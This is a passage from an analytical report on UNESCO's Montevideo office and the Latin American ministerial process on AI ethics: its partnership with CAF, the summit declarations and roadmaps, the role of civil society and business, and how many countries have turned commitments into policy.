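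Chile's assessment was part of an initiative that also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. UNESCO ran the initiative with the US-based Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Headquarters presumably coordinated it, since it spanned two continents, and Chile and Brazil have UNESCO offices of their own.

Uruguay is the clearest case of work by Montevideo staff. Paraguay is probably another, because the Montevideo director represents UNESCO there. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation, reports that more than 50 people and organisations took part in Paraguay's assessment, which UNESCO carried out with the technology ministry and the national science council. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes an assessment in a country outside Montevideo's group. A regional specialist could have helped there, but the office's location alone doesn't show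 that one did.

The same caution applies to the regional total. According to *RAM Methodology*, an undated page from the Latin American AI index (ILIA), fourteen Latin American countries were applying the method. This is a fair measure of UNESCO's reach in the region, but only an upper limit on the number of assessments there that Montevideo could have supported then.

### The office's publications on AI

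The Montevideo office has also produced its own publications on AI, including some on journalism and on Indigenous peoples. Under the Recommendation, governments should encourage news media to use AI ethically, and they should respect Indigenous peoples' control over their own data. The report on neurotechnologies that UNESCO published with CILAC is also related, since the Recommendation covers AI in devices that connect to the brain.

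Journalism belongs to UNESCO's communication and information work, not its ethics programme, but the office can take it up as a cluster office. The office's work on AI therefore extends somewhat beyond the specialist posts that seem to have brought the subject to Montevideo.

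## Who are its partners in AI ethics, and what has the work produced?

UNESCO's main partner in the region is CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. The two support and help fund ministerial summits on AI ethics, which governments take turns hosting. Between summits, a Working Group of government representatives continues the work. Companies and civil society groups also take part, though no declaration gives them a vote. The process has so far produced three declarations, two roadmaps and at least fourteen readiness assessments, but national policies that clearly resulted from it are harder to find.

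### From a planned council to a Working Group

The partnership began in May 2022, six months after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. CAF (2022) announced that its president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, and UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos had signed a letter of intent to create a Regional AI Ethics Council. National and local governments would sit on the council, which would develop methods, guidelines and training for applying the Recommendation.

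In October 2023, ministers created the Working Group "with a view to" forming this intergovernmental council (*Declaración de Santiago*, 2023). A year later, the *Montevideo Declaration* made the group a space for "permanent dialogue" and did not mention a council, so the group seems to have replaced the council in practice. Local governments lost their planned place because the group's members work through national contacts that each country appoints.

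UNESCO contributes the Recommendation and the assessment methods to the partnership, while CAF contributes money, contacts with governments that borrow from it, and its own practical guide to designing AI policies. In 2024 both offered to serve as the group's technical secretariat. Governments formally lead the group, but a secretariat that also finances much of the work probably has a lot of influence over what gets done.

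### Santiago, October 2023

Chile's science ministry hosted the first summit on 23 and 24 October 2023. Portus' *La Inteligencia Artificial (IA) en los puertos de América Latina* (2023) lists twenty countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Venezuela and three small Caribbean states.

Most of the commitments were general. The governments would take account of the Recommendation and its two assessment methods when making policy, and would begin to examine whether they needed new laws. They also favoured sharing computing capacity and coordinating their positions in international talks. The Working Group was the most concrete result. Chile became its first chair and was to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. The ministers also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF for two more years of support.

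Ramos, who worked at headquarters, spoke for UNESCO as co-organiser, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023). The ministers thanked UNESCO as a whole, so the declaration does not show how much of the preparation the Montevideo office did.

Part of the Santiago text came from researchers. In March 2023, at the regional AI conference Khipu, more than 100 specialists signed a "Montevideo Declaration" on AI and its impact in Latin America, as Mediabanco (2023) reported. They wanted governments and companies to assess the risks of AI systems and avoid reinforcing stereotypes or inequality, according to Fundación Vía Libre (2023). In Santiago, the ministers credited the Montevideo Declaration for their statement that Latin Americans should take part in research and development instead of only supplying raw data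 and low-value annotation.

The researchers' declaration, an appeal by individual specialists, is easy to confuse with the declaration that ministers adopted in the same city in October 2024, which is an agreement between governments.

### Cartagena, August 2024

Colombia held a separate ministerial summit in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. Seventeen countries took part, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. Their *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) covers AI education, governance and the conditions for developing AI in the region, such as computing capacity and models trained in Spanish and Portuguese. Most of the commitments are to exchange knowledge and good practices.

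The ministers thanked UNESCO along with several other supporters: CAF, the European Union, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Organization of American States and CEPAL. They also recognised readiness assessments by both UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. Cuba entered a reservation because some of the organisations the ministers thanked do not represent every country in the region.

Two ministerial summits on AI within two months could have split the region's efforts. The governments at the Cartagena summit tried to prevent this by endorsing the Santiago process and agreeing to consolidate the work in Montevideo that October. Still, the Cartagena summit suggests that UNESCO and CAF were not the only organizers of regional AI diplomacy, even among governments that supported them.

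### Montevideo, October 2024

UNESCO, CAF and Uruguay's digital government agency, Agesic, organised the second summit on 3 and 4 October 2024. *Declaración de Santiago*, an entry in the OECD.AI database of AI policies, lists fifteen countries that backed the Montevideo Declaration. The list omits seven of the twenty countries from Santiago, including Argentina, Costa Rica and Venezuela, and adds Curaçao and Panama.

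Other counts are higher. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) refers to twenty participating countries, and Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit* to more than twenty. Some countries probably sent officials without joining the declaration. For example, an Argentine under-secretary was due to speak on the first day, but Argentina isn't among the fifteen.

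Agesic provided the venue for the summit, and its director, Hebert Paguas, helped open it. Agesic staff moderated panels on policy design and regulation. The agency was finishing Uruguay's AI strategy at the time, so it had recent experience of the work other governments were about to begin. At the end of the summit, Uruguay took over the chair of the Working Group from Chile.

CAF's programme, *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists a visible but small role for the Montevideo office. Its director, Ernesto Fernández Polcuch, was one of three people due to give closing remarks. Ramos had the leading role for UNESCO and was due to open both days, moderate the panel on readiness assessments and present the second phase of the alliance with CAF. The programme doesn't show who drafted papers or called ministries beforehand, so the office may have done more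 than its speaking role suggests.

### The first roadmap

In Montevideo the ministers also approved the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). National contacts in the Working Group had chosen its priorities, partly to direct the help that UNESCO and CAF would give. It has eleven products under five lines of action:

| Line of action | Products |
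|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Survey of AI rules in the region; method for designing regulation; coordination on disinformation |
| Skills and the future of work | Framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchange and guide on gender; study of racism and discrimination in public security |
| Environment | Guide to using AI for disaster risk and conservation; study of AI's environmental risks |
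| Infrastructure | Study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on data for training algorithms |

The governments set a twelve-month limit for everything except the data recommendations, which they expected to take longer. The Working Group would check progress twice a year. Annual reports would also cover the use of UNESCO's assessment methods in the region.

These products are modest, mostly studies, guides and workshops, and a government could complete its part of the roadmap without changing any rules. The governments declared in 2026 that the first roadmap had enabled progress on regional instruments for AI governance, according to the summary in OECD.AI's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The summary doesn't specify which of the eleven products they finished, and no item-by-item report seems to be public. This is disappointing because the list is specific enough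 for anyone to check whether each item exists.

### Santo Domingo, June 2026

The Dominican Republic hosted the third summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, and more than twenty countries attended. The country also took over as chair of the Working Group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

The new roadmap, for 2026–2027, keeps the five lines of action and the twelve-month limit. Its planned outputs include:

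- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents
- an open online course on taking gender into account in AI policy
- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on infrastructure and on "data sandboxes", controlled settings for trying out uses of data

UNESCO, in *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026), described the first two declarations as foundations and the third as a further step, with concrete priorities. This understates how concrete the 2024 roadmap already was. The summit's two main institutional changes were to make the Working Group a permanent coordinating body and the summits annual, but in Montevideo governments had already promised permanent dialogue and annual summits. The summit after Montevideo took place almost 21 months later, well after the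 first roadmap's twelve months had ended. The Working Group's duties also stayed much the same, since the 2024 roadmap had already made it responsible for following up the products and reviewing the roadmap.

The disinformation group also builds on a 2024 plan for a subgroup of national institutions that would exchange practices, especially around elections. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that the new group will bring in technical specialists, academics and international organisations to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools. This should help governments respond to incidents, but Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, warned against expecting a technical solution. She told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false output in generative AI.

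Benotti would also have liked regional coordination on work. She thinks AI is making it harder for graduates to find junior technology jobs and putting more pressure on experienced staff. The roadmap has a line on the future of work, but none of the outputs listed above deals with working conditions.

According to SciDev.Net, Gisselle Burbano, UNESCO's head of AI ethics for Latin America, was based at the Montevideo office by the time of this summit. She told the press that she wanted the roadmap to be "ambitious and operational" despite large differences between countries in infrastructure, law and institutions.

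### Lecumberry's objection about sovereignty

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, welcomed the agreement and its work on disinformation. But he objected that the word "sovereignty" was absent, by which he means using knowledge produced by and for the region. He did not attend the summit. He helps to steer Khipu, the institution that held the conference where researchers signed their 2023 declaration.

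The omission is notable because ministers had used the term before. In Montevideo they called the roadmap an instrument to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", and in Santiago they had favoured "autonomy and independence" in decisions about AI. Negotiators may have dropped the word in 2026 to keep every government's support, but this is a guess. Agreement on such texts can be difficult. In a different forum, Ibero-American governments launched an AI alliance in November 2026 partly to strengthen digital sovereignty, and Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from it, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The split alone doesn't show that sovereignty was the reason.

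Restoring the word would not change much by itself. The 2024 text had it, but that year's roadmap included only a study of computing demand and no plan to provide computers. Lecumberry's goal would require sustained spending on research, data and infrastructure, and the studies and workshops in the new roadmap are at best preparation for that.

### Civil society

Civil society groups have gone further than the ministers on sovereignty. *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), by the international ethics organisation Globethics, sets out the views of 30 civil society and academic organisations from ten countries, along with regional and international groups. Globethics gathered these views through a survey, a webinar and a meeting in Santo Domingo the day before the summit.

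The organisations want international cooperation to aim at technological sovereignty, with measurable work on regional computing, independent audits, training and readiness assessments. They also ask for binding international rules and prohibitions on AI systems that are incompatible with human rights. They want participation by civil society and academics to be mandatory, and want these groups to have the power to request an audit or independent review where there are serious risks. In the regional process, by contrast, governments decide how much to consult, and the Recommendation is voluntary.

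UNESCO can take some credit for giving these groups a platform. Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO and Globethics organised the Santo Domingo meeting with support from the Dominican government's technology office. But the meeting was a side event, held to prepare a paper for a UN dialogue in Geneva in July, and it gave the organisations no formal say in the ministers' declaration.

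### What companies add

Companies have a more permanent channel in UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, which Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica co-chair. The council seems to have begun as a regional body. In *Unlocking the power of ethical AI in sustainable development*, the mobile industry association GSMA called it the "Ibero-American Business Council" when agreeing to join.

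At the Montevideo summit, council members mainly offered training and their own tools. UNESCO (2024) lists AI courses from Microsoft and Salesforce, a Telefónica map of job opportunities, GSMA courses for governments and a Lenovo project on sign language translation. These offers could help countries with few specialists, and many of the resources are free. They are also partly marketing, because they introduce officials and workers to the companies' products.

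Uruguay now has its own national AI ethics business council. Its board took office in March 2026 and the council launched publicly in May, according to *Uruguay a la vanguardia de una gobernanza ética de la IA* (Balsa, 2026). The Uruguayan Chamber of Information Technologies (CUTI) holds the presidency, and the other board members are Microsoft, the telecoms companies Tigo and Antel, and the software firm Quanam. Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council* (2026) describes it as a platform that connects companies with universities and public authorities. For 2026, its members planned to work on ethical practice inside companies, skills, and making Uruguay a regional reference point. Quanam (2026) adds that UNESCO chose the country as a pilot for the rest of Latin America. The plans are recent, and neither account reports any results yet.

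### Is there a conflict of interest?

The potential conflict comes from two of the regional council's other tasks. According to UNESCO's February 2024 press release *AI Ethics*, members are committed to "designing and implementing" the ethical impact assessment and to helping develop "intelligent regional regulations". Companies that sell AI would thus help design a test for products like theirs and shape the rules they must follow. Quanam also mentions shaping the "regional regulatory landscape" as part of the council's mission.

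Telefónica is open about its interest. In *A digital and sustainable economy through artificial intelligence*, it argues that rules should take account of "the sensitivities of companies already involved" in AI, to avoid harming innovation and competition. This is a legitimate view for a company to put to a regulator, but it is also a reason not to let the company help write the regulator's test.

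UNESCO justifies the arrangement by arguing that public and private actors must work together if AI is to serve the common good. At a 2024 forum in Slovenia, it got eight technology companies to commit to testing systems before release and addressing harms found afterwards. UNESCO cannot force companies to do this, so voluntary cooperation may be its only way to influence them directly. Companies also have information about their systems that outside assessors need.

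The position that Globethics compiled partly addresses this, although it concerns AI governance in general. Its supporters count concentrated market power among the region's problems and want audits by people independent of the developers. They think companies should supply information for an assessment but not control it. This seems right for the impact assessment too. Companies can reasonably test whether its questions are clear and workable, but governments and independent experts should choose the questions and decide what counts as a failure. UNESCO could reduce the concern by publishing each company's proposals and identifying which ones it accepted.

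There is a conflict of interest here, but no evidence of harm. Neither UNESCO's release nor the companies' accounts mention a safeguard that members weakened or a rule they changed. The imbalance in access is easier to show, because companies have a standing council with a stated role in the assessment tool, while the civil society groups in Santo Domingo had a side event.

### How many countries have turned commitments into policy?

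Burbano told SciDev.Net that UNESCO's most important indicator is how many countries turn the commitments into concrete public policies, not how many documents they produce. This is a good, demanding test because declarations, roadmaps and publications don't count towards it.

Readiness assessments don't count either, although they are the process's most widespread result. UNESCO reported eighteen under way in the region in October 2024. Globethics, citing an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists fourteen countries with published or completed assessments:

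- Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic had completed theirs earlier.
- Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru published theirs after April 2025.

Far fewer governments then changed their policies. The best examples are Chile, which updated its AI policy after its assessment, and Uruguay, which wrote its strategy alongside one. Both began this work before the first summit, so the assessments probably mattered more than the declarations.

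Peru may be a third case. Its government approved a national AI strategy for 2026–2030 by ministerial resolution, according to OECD.AI's *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética en América Latina*. Peru published its assessment around the same time, so one may have informed the other, but the dates alone don't establish this.

The Dominican Republic's national AI strategy should not be credited to the process, because the president launched it on 11 October 2023, twelve days before the Santiago summit (En Segundos, 2023, *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*). A planned ethics code is more closely connected to the process. *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (Fernández, 2026) reported that the government announced at the 2026 summit that it would soon adopt the code by decree,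 covering how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. The announcement does not prove that the code is in force.

On this evidence, two countries pass Burbano's test fairly clearly, and Peru and the Dominican Republic might. Other countries may have acted without attracting notice, so this count is a minimum.

The index that Globethics cites also offers little evidence that taking part leads to better policy. Uruguay scores highest of the countries mentioned, with 10 points, but Argentina is second with 9, despite being absent from both the 2024 declaration and the list of fourteen assessments. Ecuador has published an assessment and scores only 4.5, and the Dominican Republic, which now chairs the Working Group, scores 5. These scores make it hard to treat participation as a sign of good AI governance, but they can't measure the effect of the regional process because countries started from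 very different positions.

Some of the office's most tangible work is much smaller in scale. In July 2026 the Uruguayan government authorised an agreement with the Montevideo office to train 80 officials from all nineteen departments in the ethical use of AI. Presidencia de Uruguay capped the payment at $12,000, or $150 per official. The office is to design the course, provide tutors, run an ideas laboratory for departmental governments and set up a network of specialists to advise them. The agreement brings in the local governments that CAF and UNESCO wanted on their council in 2022. The state pays in stages as it approves the office's work, and half the money depends on a progress report due by 31 December 2026.
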